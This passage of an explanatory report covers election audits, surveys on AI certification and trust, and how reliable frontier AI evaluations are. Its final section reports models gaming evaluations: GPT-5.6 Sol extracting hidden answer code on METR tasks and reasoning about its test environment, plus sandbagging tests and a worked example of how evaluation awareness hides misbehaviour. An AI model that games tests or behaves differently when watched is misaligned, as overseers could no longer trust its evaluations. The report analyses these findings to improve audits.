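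The Georgia Secretary of State attributed the differences between the counts to ordinary human error, citing a study in which hand counts were wrong by up to 2%. A 2% error rate in Georgia would mean about 100,000 mistakes, eight times the winning margin. Random mistakes mostly cancel out, but it is hard to rely on an error rate that large and also call the hand count conclusive.

### What Georgians believed afterwards

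By January 2021, only 31% of Georgia Republicans were confident in the statewide count, compared with 99% of Democrats, according to the Center for Election Innovation & Research's *Confidence in the 2020-2021 Elections in Georgia* (2021). Just over half of the Republicans were not confident at all, even though the state had done a full hand count, which should have satisfied anyone worried about small samples. Republicans' confidence in the count of their own vote held up better, falling from 93% in October to 71%.

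Distrust was even greater among voters in the January Senate runoffs. MPR News' *AP VoteCast* (2021) reports that about nine in ten supporters of the Republican candidates doubted the accuracy of the presidential count. Half had no confidence in it, roughly five times the share in November. The Associated Press reported that about three-quarters said Biden had not been legitimately elected.

The main objections of some Republicans who watched the audit had little to do with counting. One told a Carter Center monitor that the marks on the paper looked fine but did not show whether the votes were legitimate. Another complained that nobody was checking signatures. Even a perfect hand count could not have answered these objections. Checking eligibility is part of a compliance audit, and Georgia's audit did not include one. The hostility of some of these observers suggests, however, that a better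 answer might not have satisfied them.

The Carter Center noticed that relations were calmer where both parties supplied members of the counting teams. Its monitors recorded interference or hostility from Republican observers in nine counties, and police escorted people out in four of them. They recorded only one incident in the three counties with two-party teams. Three counties are too few to establish a pattern, and they may have been friendlier to begin with.

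Republicans' confidence later recovered somewhat. The share who believed there was widespread fraud in 2020 fell by 15 points from its peak of 76%, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, which also found that confidence rose as Republicans won other elections. Their party had meanwhile rewritten the state's election law. Hood and McKee (2025), in *Winners, Losers, and Voter Confidence in Response to Partisan Electoral Reform*, found that Republicans who trusted the new law were more confident in the 2022 count. They attribute this mainly to voters knowing that Republicans wrote the law, rather than to what the law contains. Among Democrats, confidence in the law was almost unrelated to confidence in the count.

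The dispute continues, although no remaining evidence could settle it. The FBI seized Fulton County's 2020 ballots in 2026. In November, a judge ordered the county to give the State Election Board a digital copy of the seized records, according to PBS News' *Georgia's Fulton County ordered to give copy of 2020 election records* (2026). The board, which has a pro-Trump majority, was hours away from receiving them when a judge halted the transfer, according to Raw Story's *Last-minute twist yanks FBI-seized ballots from Trump allies' grasp* (2026). If a new count of those ballots produced a different winner, it would be hard to tell whether the 2020 count was wrong or something had happened to the ballots in the six years since.

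### Arizona and Wisconsin

In Arizona, the Republican-led state senate hired Cyber Ninjas, a Florida security company whose chief executive had promoted claims of fraud, to review the 2020 vote in Maricopa County. The senate paid $150,000, and groups run by Trump allies who had already declared the election stolen contributed about $5.7 million. The company counted about 2.1 million ballots by hand, changed its procedures during the count, and examined the paper under ultraviolet light for signs of forgery. The county later replaced its voting machines because it could not be sure that nobody had tampered with them while they were out of its control.

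The company's September 2021 report gave Biden 99 more votes and Trump 261 fewer than the official count. It also listed tens of thousands of ballots as suspicious, so Trump's supporters could cite the list and ignore the count. County officials had ordinary explanations for most of these ballots, such as voters who had moved or who shared a name and birth year with someone else.

The Wisconsin review barely involved ballots. The Republican speaker of the state assembly, Robin Vos, hired Michael Gableman, a former state supreme court justice who had publicly suggested that the election was stolen. Taxpayers paid more than $1 million for the review. In his March 2022 report, Gableman urged legislators to consider decertifying the result, although the legislature's own lawyers said the legislature had no power to do so. Vos dismissed him that August.

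Stewart describes both reviews as irregular, "without standards or precedent in election administration", and says that they confused efforts to make post-election checks more rigorous. He thinks they probably deepened skeptics' distrust and did nothing to make elections more trustworthy. The Arizona count's main finding was correct, but the count was still not good evidence for it, because nobody would have had good reason to believe Cyber Ninjas if the same procedures had produced a Trump victory.

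### Observers who approve of bad elections

The reviews in Arizona and Wisconsin cast doubt on sound results, but some international election observers endorse flawed ones. In 2004, observers from the Commonwealth of Independent States, a Russian-led group of former Soviet republics, approved the second round of Ukraine's presidential election. Observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe reported serious violations, and Ukraine's supreme court annulled the vote.

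In *Monitoring Democracy*, the political scientist Judith Kelley studied more than 600 observer missions and found that even established organisations sometimes endorse flawed elections for political reasons. Sarah Bush, Christina Cottiero and Lauren Prather have since studied the rise of low-quality or "zombie" monitors, whose approval makes it look as if outsiders have scrutinised a flawed election. A government that expects criticism from serious observers can invite zombie monitors too, and its news media can report whichever verdict the government prefers.

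Serious observers have tried to distinguish themselves by agreeing on standards. More than 50 groups have endorsed a declaration of principles adopted at the United Nations in 2005, which the Carter Center followed in Georgia. Its report shows that good observers can notice a lot, including unattended ballots and a box with a hole big enough for a hand, and still miss problems. The center concluded that the audit had confirmed the result, but a statistician working through the published tally sheets found that eleven were missing from the total.

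### Telling a sound audit from an imitation

Most of the sound audits differ from the imitations in having rules fixed in advance, secured evidence, a public method, and the power to correct the result.

| Case | Rules fixed in advance | Secured evidence | Public method | Power to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California pilots | Yes | Relied on the counties | Yes | Yes |
| Boulder, 2008 | Yes, but incomplete | Relied on the county | Yes | No |
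| Colorado since 2017 | Yes | Relies on the counties | Yes | Yes, in audited contests |
| Georgia, 2020 | Partly | Uneven | Mostly | Yes |
| Arizona, 2021 | No | No | Partly | No |
| Wisconsin, 2021–22 | No | Examined few or no ballots | No | No |

Fixed rules stop auditors from searching until they find something they like. Gableman had no stopping point, and Cyber Ninjas could change what counted as suspicious. Georgia's rule set a risk limit beforehand, but Raffensperger chose the contest after the results were in, and the counties improvised much of the procedure, including what to do when a count didn't match the ballot manifest. When one team was 20 ballots short, officials went back to the warehouse and found them stuck in a scanner box. In another county that was also 20 short, an official had the team sign the manifest and move on.

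An audit can look open even when outsiders can't check it. Cyber Ninjas streamed its count live on the internet, then fought in court to keep its records private. Georgia published its tally sheets and its spreadsheet, which let Stark show that they did not match. His finding embarrassed the state, but it is also the best evidence that the audit was open. A useful test of openness is therefore whether an outsider could use what the auditors publish to prove them wrong.

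The value of an audit's power to correct a result depends on the quality of its evidence. In Georgia, this power allowed counties to add votes they had missed. It would have been dangerous to give Cyber Ninjas the same power, because the firm had poor control of the ballots.

The list omits independence because it is a poor way to tell the real audits from the irregular ones here. Cyber Ninjas was independent of the election office it was checking, while Georgia's officials were checking their own work. But independence from the auditee matters little if the auditor depends on donors who want a particular answer, as Cyber Ninjas did.

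These features come from the same few cases they are meant to sort, so they should be expected to fit. A better test would apply them to audits whose quality is still unknown and check the results later. It would also need some elections in which the reported winner was wrong, because the California pilots and the Georgia count all upheld the reported winner, and an audit that approved every result would have done the same.

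The cases are even weaker evidence of how audits affect public confidence. Georgia's Republicans lost confidence after the audit, but over the same weeks their candidate lost, disputed the result and pressed Raffensperger to "find" the votes to reverse it. Without the hand count, their confidence might have fallen further. The Center for Election Innovation & Research thinks that officials' openness helped to limit the damage, but there is no similar state that went through the same weeks without an audit to compare with Georgia. In Arizona and Wisconsin, distrust may have led to the reviews rather than resulted from them, since legislators ordered them because many of their voters already believed the election had been stolen.

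## Surveys and experiments on AI: how people respond to audits, certificates and overseers

In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June poll of 1,690 American adults, 89% supported an independent review of the most powerful AI systems before release, and the same share wanted companies to publish their safety-test results. Evidence on how people would respond to such checks comes from polls and from experiments that mostly use invented scenarios.

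### Whom people want to check AI

Companies seem to gain public favour by undergoing audits. A survey experiment with 3,002 people, presented at the Midwest Political Science Association's 2026 conference, found that people reward firms for performing audits but value self-audits less than external ones. The published abstract doesn't give effect sizes.

British consumers approved of companies certifying their own AI about as much as they approved of commercial auditors, according to Blösser and Weihrauch's *A consumer perspective of AI certification*. The researchers showed 404 adults eight uses of AI, such as reading medical scans and pricing insurance, and asked how far they would approve of a particular kind of certifier. On a scale from 1 to 7, average approval was 4.79 for the government, 4.47 for non-profit groups, 4.19 for commercial auditors and 4.17 for companies certifying themselves.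 The government scored significantly higher than commercial auditors and self-certifying companies, but none of the other differences was statistically significant.

The two studies' results may differ because participants were asked in different ways. A conjoint experiment usually shows people the alternatives side by side, which draws attention to who did the audit. Each of Blösser and Weihrauch's participants rated only one kind of certifier, and all were told it would test the AI against the same international standards. In a pilot where each participant rated every kind, the differences between the ratings were larger. Customers often see one certificate at a time, so they too may not consider whether the company issued it to itself.

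Poll results on who should check AI also depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults that the research organisation RAND ran in spring 2025. Asked how important it is to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, 78% answered 6 or more out of 10, and 48% answered 10. RAND then asked whom people would trust with such systems, whereas a Gallup poll, described in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall), asked who should test them.

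| Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sargent and colleagues | Whom would you trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI? | "None of the above" was the commonest choice |
| Vigers and Lall | Who should test the safety of AI systems before release? | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
| Verasight | Whom do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe? | US government 30%, the developer Anthropic 14%, not familiar enough to say 56% |

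RAND's question was about running AI systems, which an independent auditor should not do. The options were governments, private firms, partnerships and no oversight at all, so someone who wanted outside experts to inspect a company's models might well have chosen "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues treat that answer as having no opinion. Because the survey had no separate "don't know", it could equally mean distrust of every institution on the list. Information might help people who are undecided, but people who distrust every institution may need a new one. Among those who chose an institution, more than half picked a multinational or a public-private partnership.

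Verasight's respondents found it much harder to say whom they would believe than to say they wanted a review. The question about Anthropic seems to refer to a particular dispute with the government, and more than half of respondents said they didn't know enough about it to answer.

Outside the United States, the preference for government over companies is weaker than these polls suggest. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Participants compared proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. They were 12 points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety ahead of innovation than one that put innovation first. Whether the government or technology firms would be in charge made only about a quarter as much difference. Brazilians slightly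 preferred the firms, while Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. The experiment was about regulation in general, but it suggests that a government seal would matter more to people in some countries than in others.

### Does a certificate raise trust?

Few users of an AI system will read an audit report, so researchers have tested whether a simple label can convey the auditors' verdict. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) used a real Swiss certificate, the Digital Trust Label, in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*. To earn it, a company must satisfy outside auditors on 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users.

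In one survey, 302 Swiss adults rated how far they would trust an AI in a high-stakes use, such as diagnosing illness or screening job applicants, and in a low-stakes use, such as recommending music. They then read about a certification label and rated the same AI again, supposing it had earned the label. On a scale from 0 to 100, average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes ones. Even with the label, average trust in high-stakes uses remained lower than trust in low-stakes uses without it.

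All participants in this survey rated the AI first without the label and then with it, and they saw the label only after answering questions about how important its criteria were. Some may have raised their ratings because they thought they were expected to, and no comparison group rated the AI twice without a label.

The researchers also interviewed 12 people. Some worried that the label could encourage "blind trust" because it doesn't show how accurate the AI is. Only two of the 12 understood "fair user interaction" as the label defines it. In the survey, 81% preferred an AI with the label, but only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI.

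Later experiments in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of order by showing the label to only some participants. The largest had 846 participants, nearly all living in the UK, who read about fictional AI systems. On seven-point scales, a "trustworthy AI" label raised trust in a system's competence by 0.77 points, trust in its goodwill and integrity by 0.99, and intention to use it by 0.55. The effects were about the same for a system that screens job applications as for one that recommends music.

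In an earlier experiment with 232 people, a label that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised trust more than a plain one. Listing the principles may help people understand what the auditors looked for, but it does not make the audit more thorough, and a company with a weak certificate could use the same design.

Some of the label's apparent benefit may be a penalty for not having one. In the largest experiment, the comparison group read that the system had *not* received a certification label, which might have made them suspicious. The researchers also found that people who saw a certified system trusted a different, uncertified system less. That reaction makes sense if the uncertified system failed its audit, but it is unfair if the developer never applied. Scharowski and colleagues point out that users cannot tell these cases apart when labels are voluntary. A public list of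 failed audits would help users do so.

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports that certification seals generally did not affect trust in AI systems, although trust did rise among people who trusted the issuing institution. Participants were least likely to understand seals for formal verification, but wanted that kind of check the most.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every possible input, whereas testers can try only some inputs. For an automated investment adviser, the property might be that it always recommends a low-risk portfolio to a client who says they dislike risk. Proving this would not show that the adviser makes money.

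Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, tested whether people trust an AI financial adviser more when there is a mathematical proof that it works correctly. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and using an online bank's adviser to invest it. One group read about an AI adviser with no information about its quality. A second read about an AI adviser certified by TÜV, a German agency best known for inspecting cars, and a third about one with the proof. A fourth group had a certified human adviser. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.16 for the AI with no information, 3.06 for the certified AI and 3.04 for the AI with the proof, and the differences were not significant. The proof did make people feel they understood the adviser better.

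Tausch and colleagues suggest several reasons for the null result. Participants may not have understood the proof, which the study explained only briefly, or they may have judged the adviser by their opinion of banks. They also had no real money at stake. Citing earlier work on website seals, Tausch and colleagues add that a label may raise trust only up to a point, so it does little for a system that people already find trustworthy enough.

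The wording of the descriptions may also have affected the results. The certified adviser's description included the caveat that certification "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly", and the verified adviser's included a similar one about its working standards. De Almeida and colleagues' participants instead read that a panel of experts had checked the AI against criteria proposed for the European Commission. Few companies would volunteer such caveats, but if they explain the different results, people may respond sensibly to an honest account of what a certificate covers.

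Another possibility is that people take good performance for granted. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, varied descriptions of companies and found that openness and concern for the public raised trust the most. Technical performance mattered less, because participants assumed the technology worked well enough for their purposes. Similarly, in the election experiments by Jaffe and colleagues, how officials conducted an audit mattered more than what it found. Customers may already believe that a product works, so they would learn more from an audit that finds a serious fault than from one that confirms their belief.

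### What people say and what they do

Most of these studies measure stated trust, which is how much people tell researchers they trust a system. Reliance is what people do, such as following a system's advice, letting it make a decision or not checking its work. Stated trust and reliance can differ. A doctor may call a diagnostic program unreliable but still accept its reading at the end of a long shift, while another may praise the program but check every scan.

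Tausch and colleagues tried to measure both by asking participants how much of the €100,000 they would hand over to the adviser.

| Adviser | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no information about quality | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Certified AI | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Verified AI | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Certified human | €59,696 | €62,500 |

The median investment was €15,000 higher with the verified AI than with the AI that came with no information. The researchers take this as a hint that verification affects behaviour even if people don't say they trust the system more. The evidence for that is weak. Investment did not differ significantly between the three AI advisers (p = 0.54), and the averages for the verified AI and the AI with no information are only €4,346 apart. Given the size of the groups and the spread of the answers, the true average effect could plausibly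 be anything from about €3,000 less to €12,000 more. Many participants also chose round numbers, so a few people moving from €50,000 to €80,000 can shift the median a long way.

People invested imaginary money, so the amounts are closer to stated intentions than to real behaviour. Even so, their stated trust explained only about a quarter of the variation in the amounts.

An experiment with warnings also compared people's trust in a chatbot with its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic (flattering and overly agreeable) chatbot about a real personal conflict. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as justified. Some participants saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when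 they were wrong. A longer version added that such agreement can harm relationships and well-being.

Both warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by about 0.17 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. Neither detectably changed how strongly people believed they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. A notice that only identified the chatbot as AI had no measurable effect.

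The contrast is less sharp than it looks for people's belief that they were right, which fell by 0.08 to 0.09 of a standard deviation. That is almost as much as trust in performance fell, but the change was not statistically significant. The result for making amends is firmer, because the longer warning had almost no effect and the data rule out an improvement as large as 0.15, the smallest the researchers had decided in advance would matter. They did not check whether anyone actually apologised.

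A regulator that measured only stated trust could wrongly conclude that such a warning had worked. Suppose 70% of users say they trust a sound system and 30% say they trust an unsound one that carries a warning. The difference, which is the measure of tracking used for elections, is 40 points. But if 65% follow the sound system's advice and 60% follow the unsound system's, the difference in reliance is only 5 points, and the warning has prevented little harm.

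People may also rely on an AI system without believing it is safe, because they have no choice. A job applicant may have to go through an AI screening system, and an employee may have to use whatever software the employer bought. They may abandon the system or campaign against it when they get the chance. A measure of safe use therefore needs to record both what people do with a system and whether they think it deserves their confidence.

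### Testing whether confidence is deserved

None of the label and warning experiments described above gave some people a sound system and others an unsound one. Scharowski, de Almeida and Tausch and their colleagues described hypothetical systems, and Ibrahim and colleagues gave everyone the same chatbot. Blösser and Weihrauch varied who did the checking but described the same tests each time. Tausch and colleagues came closest to varying audit quality. They compared an adviser backed by a mathematical proof with one backed by a certificate of good procedures, which is much weaker evidence of correct behaviour, but participants trusted both about equally. Like most of the election experiments, these studies show what raises confidence, but not whether that confidence is deserved.

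People respond strongly to results. At the end of the investment study, half the participants learned that their adviser had gained 10% a year for five years, and the other half learned that it had lost 3% a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after a gain than after a loss, a far larger difference than any between the kinds of adviser. The researchers had told participants that market conditions were partly responsible, so the returns were weak evidence of the adviser's quality. Many voters likewise judged the vote count by who had won.

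A certificate might make people lose more trust in an AI system when it fails. OwnYourAI, an AI vendor, summarises research in which people were more disappointed by an unreliable system if it had a certificate, and so lost more trust in it. A vendor's summary is thin evidence, and Tausch and colleagues looked for a similar backlash and found no clear signs of one. If the effect is real, it would give companies a reason not to seek certificates they don't deserve. But users would lose confidence only after the system had failed them, whereas a good audit should warn them beforehand.

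*Verified, not generated* (2026) studied a university course in which an expert checked AI-generated study materials and labelled them as verified. Students trusted the label because they knew the checker from tutorials. The paper warns that they might keep trusting it even if the checks became cursory, for instance because the volume of material grew faster than the time available to check it. It recommends keeping a record of what was checked, by whom and when. An experiment could test whether students would notice if that record got worse.

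Such an experiment would need a real AI assistant, real money and audits of different quality. Suppose participants earn money for answering questions, and get 70% right without help. Half receive an assistant that is right 90% of the time, and the rest receive a version that the researchers have weakened to be right only 60% of the time. Participants should generally follow the good assistant and ignore the bad one.

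The researchers would audit both versions in two ways. In the thorough audit, they would test each version on 200 randomly chosen questions and pass it if it answered at least 80% correctly. This audit would almost always pass the good version and fail the bad one. In the careless audit, they would use ten questions chosen because both versions answer them correctly, so both would pass. Each participant would see one genuine audit result and a short, accurate description of how the auditors reached it. Two more groups, one for each version of the assistant, would see no audit.

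Participants would first say how confident they were in the assistant, then answer each question alone, see the assistant's answer and decide whether to switch. The researchers could calculate tracking separately for stated confidence and for switching when the assistant disagreed. After a thorough audit, both scores should be high. A careless audit, like a worthless election audit, should leave confidence roughly where it would be without one. If passing a careless audit raised confidence as much as passing a thorough one, people would be trusting the certificate regardless of how carefully the audit was done.

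The researchers could repeat the confidence question after every 20 answers to see how quickly experience corrects the confidence people gained from a misleading pass. They could also show some people a simple seal and others a grade or a full report, to see which format best helps people recognise a careless audit.

The experiment would need many more people than the investment study, which had about 130 in each group. If each participant made one yes-or-no choice, detecting a ten-point difference in tracking between the two audits could take about 800 people for each combination of assistant and audit. That is more than 3,000 in all, not counting the groups that saw no audit. Fewer people would be needed if each answered many questions.

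## Studies of AI evaluations in use: how reliable their verdicts are

When researchers weaken an AI assistant for an experiment, they know which version is worse. With a new frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), developers, customers and governments have to rely on evaluations to find out how it compares with others. If those evaluations are inaccurate, even people who follow the results closely will trust the wrong systems.

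### Who tests frontier models

Developers do most of the testing themselves and usually publish the results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. For GPT-5.6, which went live in July 2026, OpenAI tested its abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI research. OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to drop its safeguards on many kinds of request. The search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100 chip.

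Outside evaluators also tested the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined its alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the goals its developer intended) and how well people can monitor it. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, tested for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. METR, a nonprofit, measured the length of software tasks the model could complete on its own.

These evaluators are small compared with the companies they test. Brundage and colleagues put METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo's at 15 to 20, while AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on developers for early access and free use of their models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports up to September 2026. Developers cooperated on 12 of them, and the other three cover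 Chinese models.

In January 2026, most outside evaluators could only prompt a model and read its answers, as any customer can. According to Brundage and colleagues, they rarely if ever saw its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), its training data or its internal workings. Some developers also changed the model partway through an evaluation, which invalidated the earlier results.

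A few evaluators have more access than that. To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version of it, and the raw chain of thought. In February and March 2026, METR also assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), this included access to those companies' most capable internal models.

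Even evaluators with good access have little time. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the published figures with help from an AI model and some spot checks:

| Model | Outside evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | Eight days |
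| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | Three working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | Eight days |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, an evaluation period of at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks. None of these evaluations lasted that long, although others with no published duration may have. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop.

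Developers also decide which evaluators get access to their models. In September 2026, Anthropic did not give AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although AISI had tested Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

### How a test can give the wrong answer

A model that has seen a test's questions in training can score well by remembering the answers, and training on similar questions also helps. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured this effect with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They trained versions of a model on the same amount of material but varied the share that came from the Arena. Increasing that share from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate set of Arena-style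 questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

Leaked questions could cause a false alarm on a test of dangerous abilities by making a model look more capable than it is, or make it look safer than it is on a test of good behaviour. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to promise not to train on evaluators' data.

Some tests measure something other than what they claim to. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of software task (judged by how long it takes a skilled person) that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on these tasks. On one, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate therefore depended on how it scored the cheating:

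| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them a robust measure of the model's abilities. The tasks were meant to measure software skill, but the results also reflected how readily the model exploited flaws in the test.

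Weak effort by the testers causes the opposite error, making a model look less capable than it is. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 research-level mathematics problems. The model solved six problems (13%) in each run and eight (17%) across the two. Someone trying to misuse a model could make hundreds of attempts and use better tools than the evaluators did. The post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes METR for not testing models in Claude Code or Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI.

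More effort may not help if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behaves differently as a result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. Testers will see misbehaviour in only 2% of tests. If the next version recognises 90% of tests, the observed rate will halve to 1%, although the model behaves no better in real use.

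Evaluators have found signs that models recognise when they are being tested, but have not established how far this distorts their verdicts. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users' or developer's work, and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. However, it thought evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's alignment tests, which had missed some minor misbehaviour. A few months later, METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. Callahan reports in *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway* that Apollo and AISI found similar evidence. The US government still cleared the model for release under a voluntary testing scheme.

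### Private tests on a public leaderboard

A developer can mislead people with accurate scores by publishing only the best one. Singh and colleagues investigated this on Chatbot Arena, whose rankings had become a standard way to compare AI models. They combined records of about 2 million votes, covering 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025.

Singh and colleagues found that some developers tested many unreleased model variants under anonymous names, then published a score only for the version they chose to release. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten in early 2025. They found no private variants from academic labs, and concluded that only some developers knew they could submit so many.

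Choosing the highest-scoring of several variants can raise a developer's score even if all the variants are equally good, because votes are noisy and the highest score is likely to be partly luck. The researchers tested this by submitting two identical copies of a model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

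The margins of error for the identical copies were about 21 points either way. If these are the usual 95% margins, choosing the better of two identical copies adds about 6 points to the rating on average, and choosing the best of 27 adds about 20. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of votes, so the advantage is small but can move a model up several places.

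Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed. It said that the difference between the two identical copies' scores was within the margin of error. By its own analysis, choosing among 50 variants adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and this advantage fades as people vote on the released model. Arena also objected that the paper's much larger estimates came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation between models. The paper gives inconsistent estimates of the gain, with about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

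New votes gradually remove the effect of luck, as Arena says. But a developer can exploit a 17-point difference between identical models even if such differences are not unusual, and a model gets most of its publicity at launch, before new votes correct its score. New votes also don't remove real differences between variants, so a developer with 27 variants can find the one Arena's voters like best. Arena considers this useful because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the voters' favorite is the best model only if they want what other users need, and the ArenaHard experiment suggests that a model can become much better at Arena-style questions without improving much elsewhere.

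The software developer Simon Willison thought Arena's first response, on social media, had missed the main point. Arena had stressed that it published scores only for released models, but that policy lets a developer discard its other scores. The discarded scores would also show how consistently a company builds good models.

Another dispute was mostly about definitions. Arena said that the paper put open models' share of the leaderboard at 8.8% and that the true figure was 40.9%. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models alone, and another 29.7% for open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose developers keep other parts private. The two shares total 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

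Both sides had an interest in the outcome. The paper acknowledges that eight of its 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and limit how many variants each developer could test privately, perhaps to three at a time. Arena instead promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. This would warn readers that the score might partly reflect luck, but the discarded variants' scores would stay hidden. Arena also promised to mark retired models clearly, after Singh and colleagues found that 205 models had quietly dropped out of the voting while only 47 were on the official list of retired models.

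### Who paid for FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI announced in November 2024. According to Fortune (2025), models such as GPT-4 and Gemini scored less than 2%. In December, OpenAI unveiled its o3 model and reported a score of just over 25%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

A contractor for Epoch AI complained on the forum LessWrong that the mathematicians who wrote the FrontierMath problems had not known about OpenAI's funding. Most of them had believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, The Decoder reported. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see them and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch AI was holding back. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's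 permission to reveal the company's involvement publicly. But the contract did not stop it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open with them.

The holdout set was supposed to make independent testing possible. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, described it as if it already existed. But according to The Decoder, the lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that Epoch AI was still developing the holdout set and could not vouch for o3's score until it had tested the model on those problems. Epoch AI had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the other problems, according to Besiroglu's reply in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*.

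None of this shows that OpenAI cheated, and Glazer believed that it had reported the score accurately. But Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) point out in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that access to a test can distort the results even if nobody trains on it. For example, a developer could try several versions of a model on the problems and release the one that did best, much as developers could on Chatbot Arena.

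Later results for a different model, GPT-5 Pro, give some reassurance. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems in the hardest part of the benchmark, and Epoch AI held back the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 held-back problems (25%) and three of the 28 OpenAI had access to (11%). Leaked answers should have produced the opposite pattern. Eight solved problems are too few to rule out a small advantage from access, and they cannot settle the question about o3.

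Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors and the public about sponsors and their access to data. It now states on its benchmark page that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid. The following month, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. If a third of a test's answer key is wrong, someone who solves every problem correctly will score only about 67%.

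The public criticism in 2025 was about who had paid and who had seen the questions. The errors may have affected the scores more, but nearly all the problems were private, which helped keep them out of training data but gave outsiders little chance to find the errors.

### When a limited check passes for an audit

Audit-washing means claiming that an assessment provides assurance about more than it examined. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) describes two early cases among companies that screen job applicants. Pymetrics advertised a "third-party audit" that it had funded and several of its employees had co-written. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting its audit's results, and anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

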